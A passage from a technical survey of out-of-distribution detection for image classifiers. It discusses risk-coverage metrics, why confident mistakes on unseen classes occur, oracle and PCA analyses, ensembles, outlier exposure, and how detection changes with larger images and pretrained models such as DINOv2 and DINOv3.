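Petersen and colleagues give the area for a perfect classifier as 12.5%, but this depends on what the error rate is divided by. At a coverage c above one half, a perfect classifier has accepted a share c − 0.5 of all the images in error. Dividing by all images gives an area of:

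∫ (c − 0.5) dc from 0.5 to 1 = 12.5%

Dividing by accepted images, as is usual for risk-coverage curves, gives:

∫ (c − 0.5) / c dc from 0.5 to 1 = 0.5 − 0.5 log 2 = 15.3%

Their best method had an area of 18.3%. It trains the network to account for small random changes in the image and scores an image by how such changes affect the comparison between classes. This area is 5.8 points from perfect if the measured areas were calculated by dividing by the number of all images, and 3.0 points from perfect if they were calculated by dividing by the number of accepted images.

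The other results suggest the second reading. Ordering the images at random would give an area of about 25% with the first kind of division and about 50% with the second. One score, applied to a network without matching training, had an area of 32.0%. That would be considerably worse than random with the first kind of division, which is possible but unlikely for a score computed from the network's own predictions.

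A perfect classifier's area also depends on the mixture. If a share π of the images is foreign and errors are divided by the number of accepted images, the area is π + (1 − π) log(1 − π). It is 0.5% when a tenth of the images are letters and 15.3% when half are. Adding all 20,800 test letters to the 10,000 digits would raise it to 31.0%, twice the area on the original mixture, only because the test included more letters.

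DS-AURC avoids this ceiling by counting coverage over ID images alone. A classifier that labels every digit correctly and ranks every digit above every letter reaches full coverage without accepting a letter, so its area is zero whatever the mix of digits and letters. An imperfect classifier's area still depends on the mix, because each accepted letter increases the share of wrong labels. An imperfect detector's F1 score also depends on the mix. Detector X scored 72.0% with 10,000 foreign images, but it would score 79.1% with 1,000 foreign images and the same refusal rates.

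## Diagnostic studies: confident mistakes and the step to larger images

A classifier accepts some images from unseen datasets at almost any usable threshold, because it labels them as confidently as it labels ordinary digits. Valdenegro-Toro's MNIST network, for example, gave some clothing images very low entropy despite its AUROC of 0.97, and ensembles gave similar results. Other researchers have tried to explain such mistakes and to test whether larger images and larger models make them rarer.

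### What training rewards

A classifier is trained to separate the known classes. Every training image belongs to one of these classes, so training doesn't reward features that would identify images from unseen datasets.

Suppose a network only has to distinguish the digits 0 and 1. It could do this with a single feature, the brightness c of the image's centre (from 0 to 1), since a 0 is empty in the middle. A typical 0 has c = 0.05 and a typical 1 has c = 0.6, and the logit for "1" exceeds the logit for "0" by 20(c − 0.3). The network then assigns a typical 1 a 99.8% probability of being a "1". It assigns 99.999% to a picture of a shoe with c = 0.9, so it is more confident about the shoe than about the digit. A score based on distance from the typical values could catch the shoe, because 0.9 is far from both. But a handwritten T could have the same c as a typical 1, 0.6, and then no score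 computed from c alone could distinguish them.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, found both faults in real networks. They trained a small convolutional network to separate cars from trucks in CIFAR-10, then showed it dogs. It confidently labelled many of the dogs as trucks, with almost the same distribution of confidence as for real trucks.

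They also trained a larger network, a ResNet-18, on three CIFAR-10 classes: airplanes, cats and trucks. It classified these with 95% accuracy, but its features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with its features for cats. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than the 0.5 expected by chance. If dogs and familiar images had identical score distributions, a threshold that refused 5% of familiar images would accept 95% of the dogs.

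Training did not require the network to learn how dogs differ from cats, since anything that separates animals from vehicles was enough. Such a failure is unusually likely with only three known classes, so this example shows that it can happen but not how often it does. But Li, Lu and colleagues found similar cases in networks trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K. For example, scores based on the logits could hardly distinguish familiar photographs from pictures of striped textures.

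### Doubt about the label and doubt about the source

Li, Lu and colleagues argue that most detectors fail to measure how likely an image is to come from a different source. A softmax score measures uncertainty about which known label is right, and a feature distance measures how unusual the features are.

Label doubt can mislead because it can be low for foreign images, such as the dogs labelled as trucks, and high for familiar ones, such as photographs that show several objects. Li, Lu and colleagues used human annotations to find these multi-object photographs in ImageNet and compared them with ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from classes outside ImageNet-1K. The AUROC for separating the two sets was only about 0.6.

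This is a practical consequence of the earlier result that the best refusal rule depends on both r(x), the probability of a wrong label, and g(x), the relative frequency of the image among foreign inputs. Label doubt can still help detect foreign inputs because it can be correlated with whether an input is foreign. Valdenegro-Toro's AUROC of 0.97 is an example. How well label doubt works for detection has to be measured for each network and dataset.

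Abstention thresholds worked badly on ImageNet. Li, Lu and colleagues tested 14 pretrained models against three unseen datasets, using thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images. On average, thresholds on the softmax score accepted 66.5% of the unseen datasets' images, and those on the largest logit, entropy and energy each accepted more than 60%.

Modelling the familiar images more accurately does not necessarily improve detection. In a one-dimensional example from the same paper, ID inputs are normally distributed around 0 and OOD inputs around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the ID inputs assigns −2 and 2 the same density. Using that density as the score gives an AUROC of about 0.855, whereas treating higher values as more suspicious gives 0.921. The second score does better because it uses the fact that OOD inputs tend to be higher, which cannot be learned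 from the ID data alone.

### An oracle that has seen both datasets

A detector may fail because the features contain too little information or because the score uses them badly. To separate these causes, Li, Lu and colleagues took four networks trained on ImageNet-1K: two ResNets and two vision transformers (ViTs), which process an image as a sequence of patches. For each network and unseen dataset, they trained a linear classifier to tell ID features from OOD features and tested it on held-out features of both kinds. They call this classifier an oracle because a real detector would have no OOD features to train on.

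Even the oracle could not clearly separate the harder datasets. Li, Lu and colleagues treat one minus the oracle's AUROC as the error that no feature-based method can remove.

That is an estimate, not a strict limit, because the oracle is linear. If the ID features formed a ball and the OOD features a shell around it, a linear oracle would do no better than chance, while distance from the centre would separate them perfectly. The oracle also uses only the last hidden layer, and earlier layers may contain information that the last one lacks.

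The rest of the error comes largely from features that are irrelevant to the foreign dataset. Suppose a network has 768 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1 on ID images. The squared Mahalanobis distance of an ID image then averages 768, with a standard deviation of about 39. A foreign image that differs by five standard deviations in one feature and is ordinary in the rest adds only 25 to this total, which is less than one standard deviation and so is easy to miss. If the detector used only 32 features, including the relevant one, the average would be 32 and the standard deviation 8, so the same 25 would be a clear difference of about three standard deviations.

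Li, Lu and colleagues tested how much such a choice could help. They applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most, to the ID and OOD features together. They kept the leading 32, 64, 128 or 256 components, whichever number gave the Mahalanobis distance the highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than ten points on average, and for the ViTs it closed nearly all the gap to the oracle.

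A designer couldn't make this choice in practice because it requires the foreign images. The choice also doesn't carry over from one foreign dataset to another. For the smaller ViT, the 32 components chosen with ImageNet-OOD improved detection on that dataset but worsened it on textures and on iNaturalist's nature photographs.

Some of the ten points may not depend on foreign images. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* found that several detectors improved when PCA was fitted to training images alone. But Relative Mahalanobis and ViM, two existing methods that try to discount irrelevant features using only ID data, gave the ViTs little or no improvement on ImageNet-OOD.

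### Ensembles, outlier exposure and scale

Ensembles and Bayesian networks are meant to detect foreign images through epistemic uncertainty. Li, Lu and colleagues object that this uncertainty shrinks as ID data accumulate, even though the foreign images remain just as foreign. They trained a Bayesian last layer on fixed ResNet-18 features to classify airplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training set grew, detection performance fell toward that of an ordinary classifier.

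Raina and Schmah found the opposite on MNIST, where mutual information detected clothing better with more training digits. They trained the whole network, so more digits could also improve its features, whereas Li, Lu and colleagues kept the features fixed. The theoretical argument is also weaker for whole networks. Two networks can make the same predictions on every digit but different predictions on a shoe, and training on more digits may not remove that difference. The objection therefore shows that epistemic uncertainty can disappear where it is needed, but not that it always will.

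Outlier exposure trains a classifier to spread its probabilities evenly over the known classes when it sees an image from an outlier collection. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, this improved detection of most unseen datasets but not of MNIST, whose images look very different from photographs. It also reduced accuracy by over 10% on pictures of the CIFAR-10 classes that were corrupted or came from a different source. An OOD test doesn't measure this loss, because none of those pictures belongs to a new class.

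An extra "none of these" class had a similar weakness. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the outliers. It learned to refuse bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to the known classes.

Scale helped more. The next table shows the share of foreign images that the smallest ResNet and ViT-G/14 each accepted at a 5% false refusal rate. ViT-G/14 is the largest DINOv2 model and was trained on internet images without class labels.

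| Unseen dataset and score | ResNet-18 | ViT-G/14 DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-OOD, softmax | 83.2% | 56.2% |
| ImageNet-OOD, largest logit | 84.6% | 44.8% |
| Textures, softmax | 71.0% | 48.0% |
| Textures, largest logit | 57.1% | 34.4% |

The large model still missed between a third and just over half of the out-of-distribution images. On ImageNet-OOD, the oracle had an error of over 5% using the model's features, and the best existing detector did clearly worse. The features of larger models therefore seem to contain much of the necessary information, but current scores don't use all of it.

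### The reply from error avoidance

Someone who uses a classifier may care only whether an image's label is right, not where the image came from. For that person, *out-of-distribution* detection would be a way to avoid wrong labels. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) describes the purpose of out-of-distribution detection as filtering out inputs for which the model cannot make proper predictions. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) likewise treats unseen classes as one of several sources of error that a single evaluation should cover. In *TrustLoRA* (2025), the ideal rule accepts only correctly classified inputs from known classes. The joint evaluation by Li, Sha and colleagues has the same aim.

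On this view, it makes sense to measure label doubt. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) supports the reply by comparing the best rule for avoiding wrong labels, Chow's rule, with the best rule for detecting foreign images, a threshold on g(x). The paper argues that these rules refuse different images, so methods designed for OOD detection often get worse at separating right labels from wrong ones.

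The reply answers some of the results that Li, Lu and colleagues report. For example, it makes sense to refuse a digit halfway between a 4 and a 9, even though it is familiar. It is less clear whether to refuse a photograph that shows both a desk and a computer, because either label might be acceptable, and refusing would then discard a usable answer.

The reply also applies when the source changes but the classes stay the same. Li, Lu and colleagues tested BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A softmax-score threshold that accepted 95% of familiar sentence pairs also accepted 95.6% of pairs from SNLI, a dataset based on image captions. They count this as a failure of detection, but SNLI uses the same three labels, so accepting a pair does harm only if BART labels it wrongly. They also write that many users would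 rather have a model cope with such changes than flag them.

The reply doesn't answer the criticism for unseen classes, whichever aim the designer has. A classifier that knows only airplanes, cats and trucks gives every dog a wrong label, so both aims require it to refuse every dog. The true r(x) of a dog is 1, but the softmax score estimates it as close to 0 because training never included an image for which all the labels were wrong. The same is true of striped textures and ImageNet-OOD.

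How much this matters to someone trying to avoid errors depends on how common unseen classes are. Suppose a classifier with 95% accuracy on familiar images receives 10,000 images, of which 100 are dogs. If it refuses nothing, it makes about 495 ordinary mistakes and 100 mistakes on dogs, so a score that catches ordinary mistakes is more useful. If half the images are dogs, it makes about 250 ordinary mistakes and 5,000 on dogs.

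### From dataset pairs to ImageNet

Researchers doubted early on that pairs such as MNIST against FashionMNIST could predict how detectors behave on realistic images. In 2019, OD-test found lower accuracy on larger photographs. In *What classifiers know what they don't?*, Belghazi and Lopez-Paz (2021) criticised tests for using small images and taking their unseen classes from a second dataset. They called these tests simplistic and wrote that researchers learn little from them about the real world.

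Their alternative, ImageNot, takes both familiar and unseen classes from ImageNet, so a detector can't rely on differences in how two datasets were made. They averaged the features of each of the 1,000 classes, then repeatedly merged the most similar classes into groups until two groups remained. They took 266 classes from one group as ID and 266 from the other as OOD.

An ordinary ResNet-50 had an AUROC of 0.869 with the entropy score. At a threshold set to accept 95% of held-out familiar images, it refused only 38% of images from the unseen classes. For comparison, Raina's entropy score refused 94% of FashionMNIST images at a 5% false refusal rate.

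We can't attribute this gap to image size alone, because ImageNot also has far more classes and draws both sets from one source. Harder splits than ImageNot are also possible. The last two groups to merge are the least alike, so many of its unseen classes should differ considerably from the familiar ones. A split that put similar dog breeds on opposite sides would probably be harder.

Some methods that had done well on small images did not do well on larger ones. Feature density was among the best methods for detecting clothing on Dirty-MNIST, but Belghazi and Lopez-Paz could not get competitive results from it on the larger images, and they suspect the large number of classes is the reason. Averaging five ordinary networks raised the AUROC from 0.869 to 0.874, but the average refused 37.5% of unseen images, compared with 38.2% for one network, a difference well within the variation between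 runs.

The *Systematic Analysis* examines in more detail how the best score changes. It compares a convolutional network trained from scratch with a pretrained ViT, on datasets with 10 to 200 classes. It sorts the unseen datasets into near, middle and far using CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. Statistical tests are used to find which scores tie for best.

| What the score has to detect | Convolutional network | Pretrained ViT |
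|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels on familiar images | Scores based on class probabilities | Scores based on class probabilities |
| Near OOD images | Energy, largest logit, distance to neighbours | Gradient size, PCA-based reconstruction error |
| Middle and far OOD images | Distance to neighbours, class averages or decision boundaries | Gradient size, PCA-based reconstruction error |

According to the analysis, the learned features matter more than the formula for the score. It can't separate the effect of the ViT's architecture from that of its pretraining, because the two networks differ in both. By its own account, its rankings may not apply to larger or newer models.

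The advantage of one simple score over another can depend on the dataset. The analysis cites earlier work in which the largest logit was only slightly better than the largest softmax probability on CIFAR-10, but more than ten AUROC points better on some large datasets. With many similar classes, a familiar photograph can have a low softmax probability because several labels are plausible.

### Near and far images with large pretrained models

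Recent studies often use a large pretrained model as a fixed source of features. If the model learned without class labels, its features are not limited to those that separate the known classes, so the cat-and-dog problem may be less severe.

Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, tested three sizes of DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. Their simplest detector measures the Mahalanobis distance to the average of all ID features and needs no class labels. They tested it on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-200 (200 ImageNet classes). SSB-hard and NINCO are collections of near-OOD photographs. The figures are AUROCs.

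| Dataset pair | Small | Base | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 0.997 | 0.990 | 0.983 |
| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 0.864 | 0.923 | 0.970 |
| ImageNet-200 against SSB-hard | 0.714 | 0.795 | 0.865 |
| ImageNet-200 against NINCO | 0.700 | 0.800 | 0.908 |

A researcher who tested only on SVHN would choose the small model, which is the worst of the three on both ImageNet tests. The models rank in the same order on CIFAR-100, the near dataset, as on the larger photographs. In this experiment, a small-image test therefore predicted which model would do better on larger images only when the foreign images resembled the familiar ones. CIFAR-100 did not predict the level of performance, since every model did worse on ImageNet-200.

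The choice of detector mattered less as the models grew. Barkley and colleagues compared the Mahalanobis distance with a more complex score based on a diffusion model, and the gap in average AUROC on ImageNet-200 fell from 0.093 with the small model to 0.005 with the large one.

*Representation Trajectories Matter* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 pretrained models on the OpenOOD benchmarks for MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K. The main comparison leaves out saturated results and covers 152 cases, with each of the 38 models tested on the four benchmarks other than MNIST. Across these cases, the Mahalanobis distance on features scaled to length one averaged an FPR95 of 42.9% for near OOD images and 24.8% for far ones. Lower is better under either definition of FPR95.

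They then added a score for how an image's features change from layer to layer. This reduced the figure for far OOD images by 5.6 points but the figure for near ones by only 2.1. Their explanation is that a near OOD image often gets a confident, plausible label and passes through the network much as a real member of that class would. This resembles the problem of the dogs labelled as cats. Still, the extra score improved both figures, so the earlier layers seem to hold some information that a last-layer detector misses.

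Detectors based on CLIP also do worse on near OOD images. With ImageNet-1K as the ID dataset, the method in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) had an AUROC of 96.7% on textures but 84.2% on NINCO.

Even the small greyscale datasets have no fixed order of difficulty for such models. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) tests detectors that compare an image with the written names of the known classes, without training on those classes. With MNIST as the ID dataset, the order of difficulty of notMNIST and FashionMNIST reverses when the detector uses PE-Core, another pretrained model, instead of CLIP.

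Pretraining also makes it harder to say what a model has never seen. Li, Lu and colleagues found that some models were much better at detecting ImageNet-OOD images than others with almost the same classification accuracy. The better ones had been pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the source of ImageNet-OOD's images. These images belonged to none of the 1,000 classes that the models had to recognise, but the models had already learned features from the same collection. A good result on such a test may therefore not carry over to objects that were also missing from the pretraining data.
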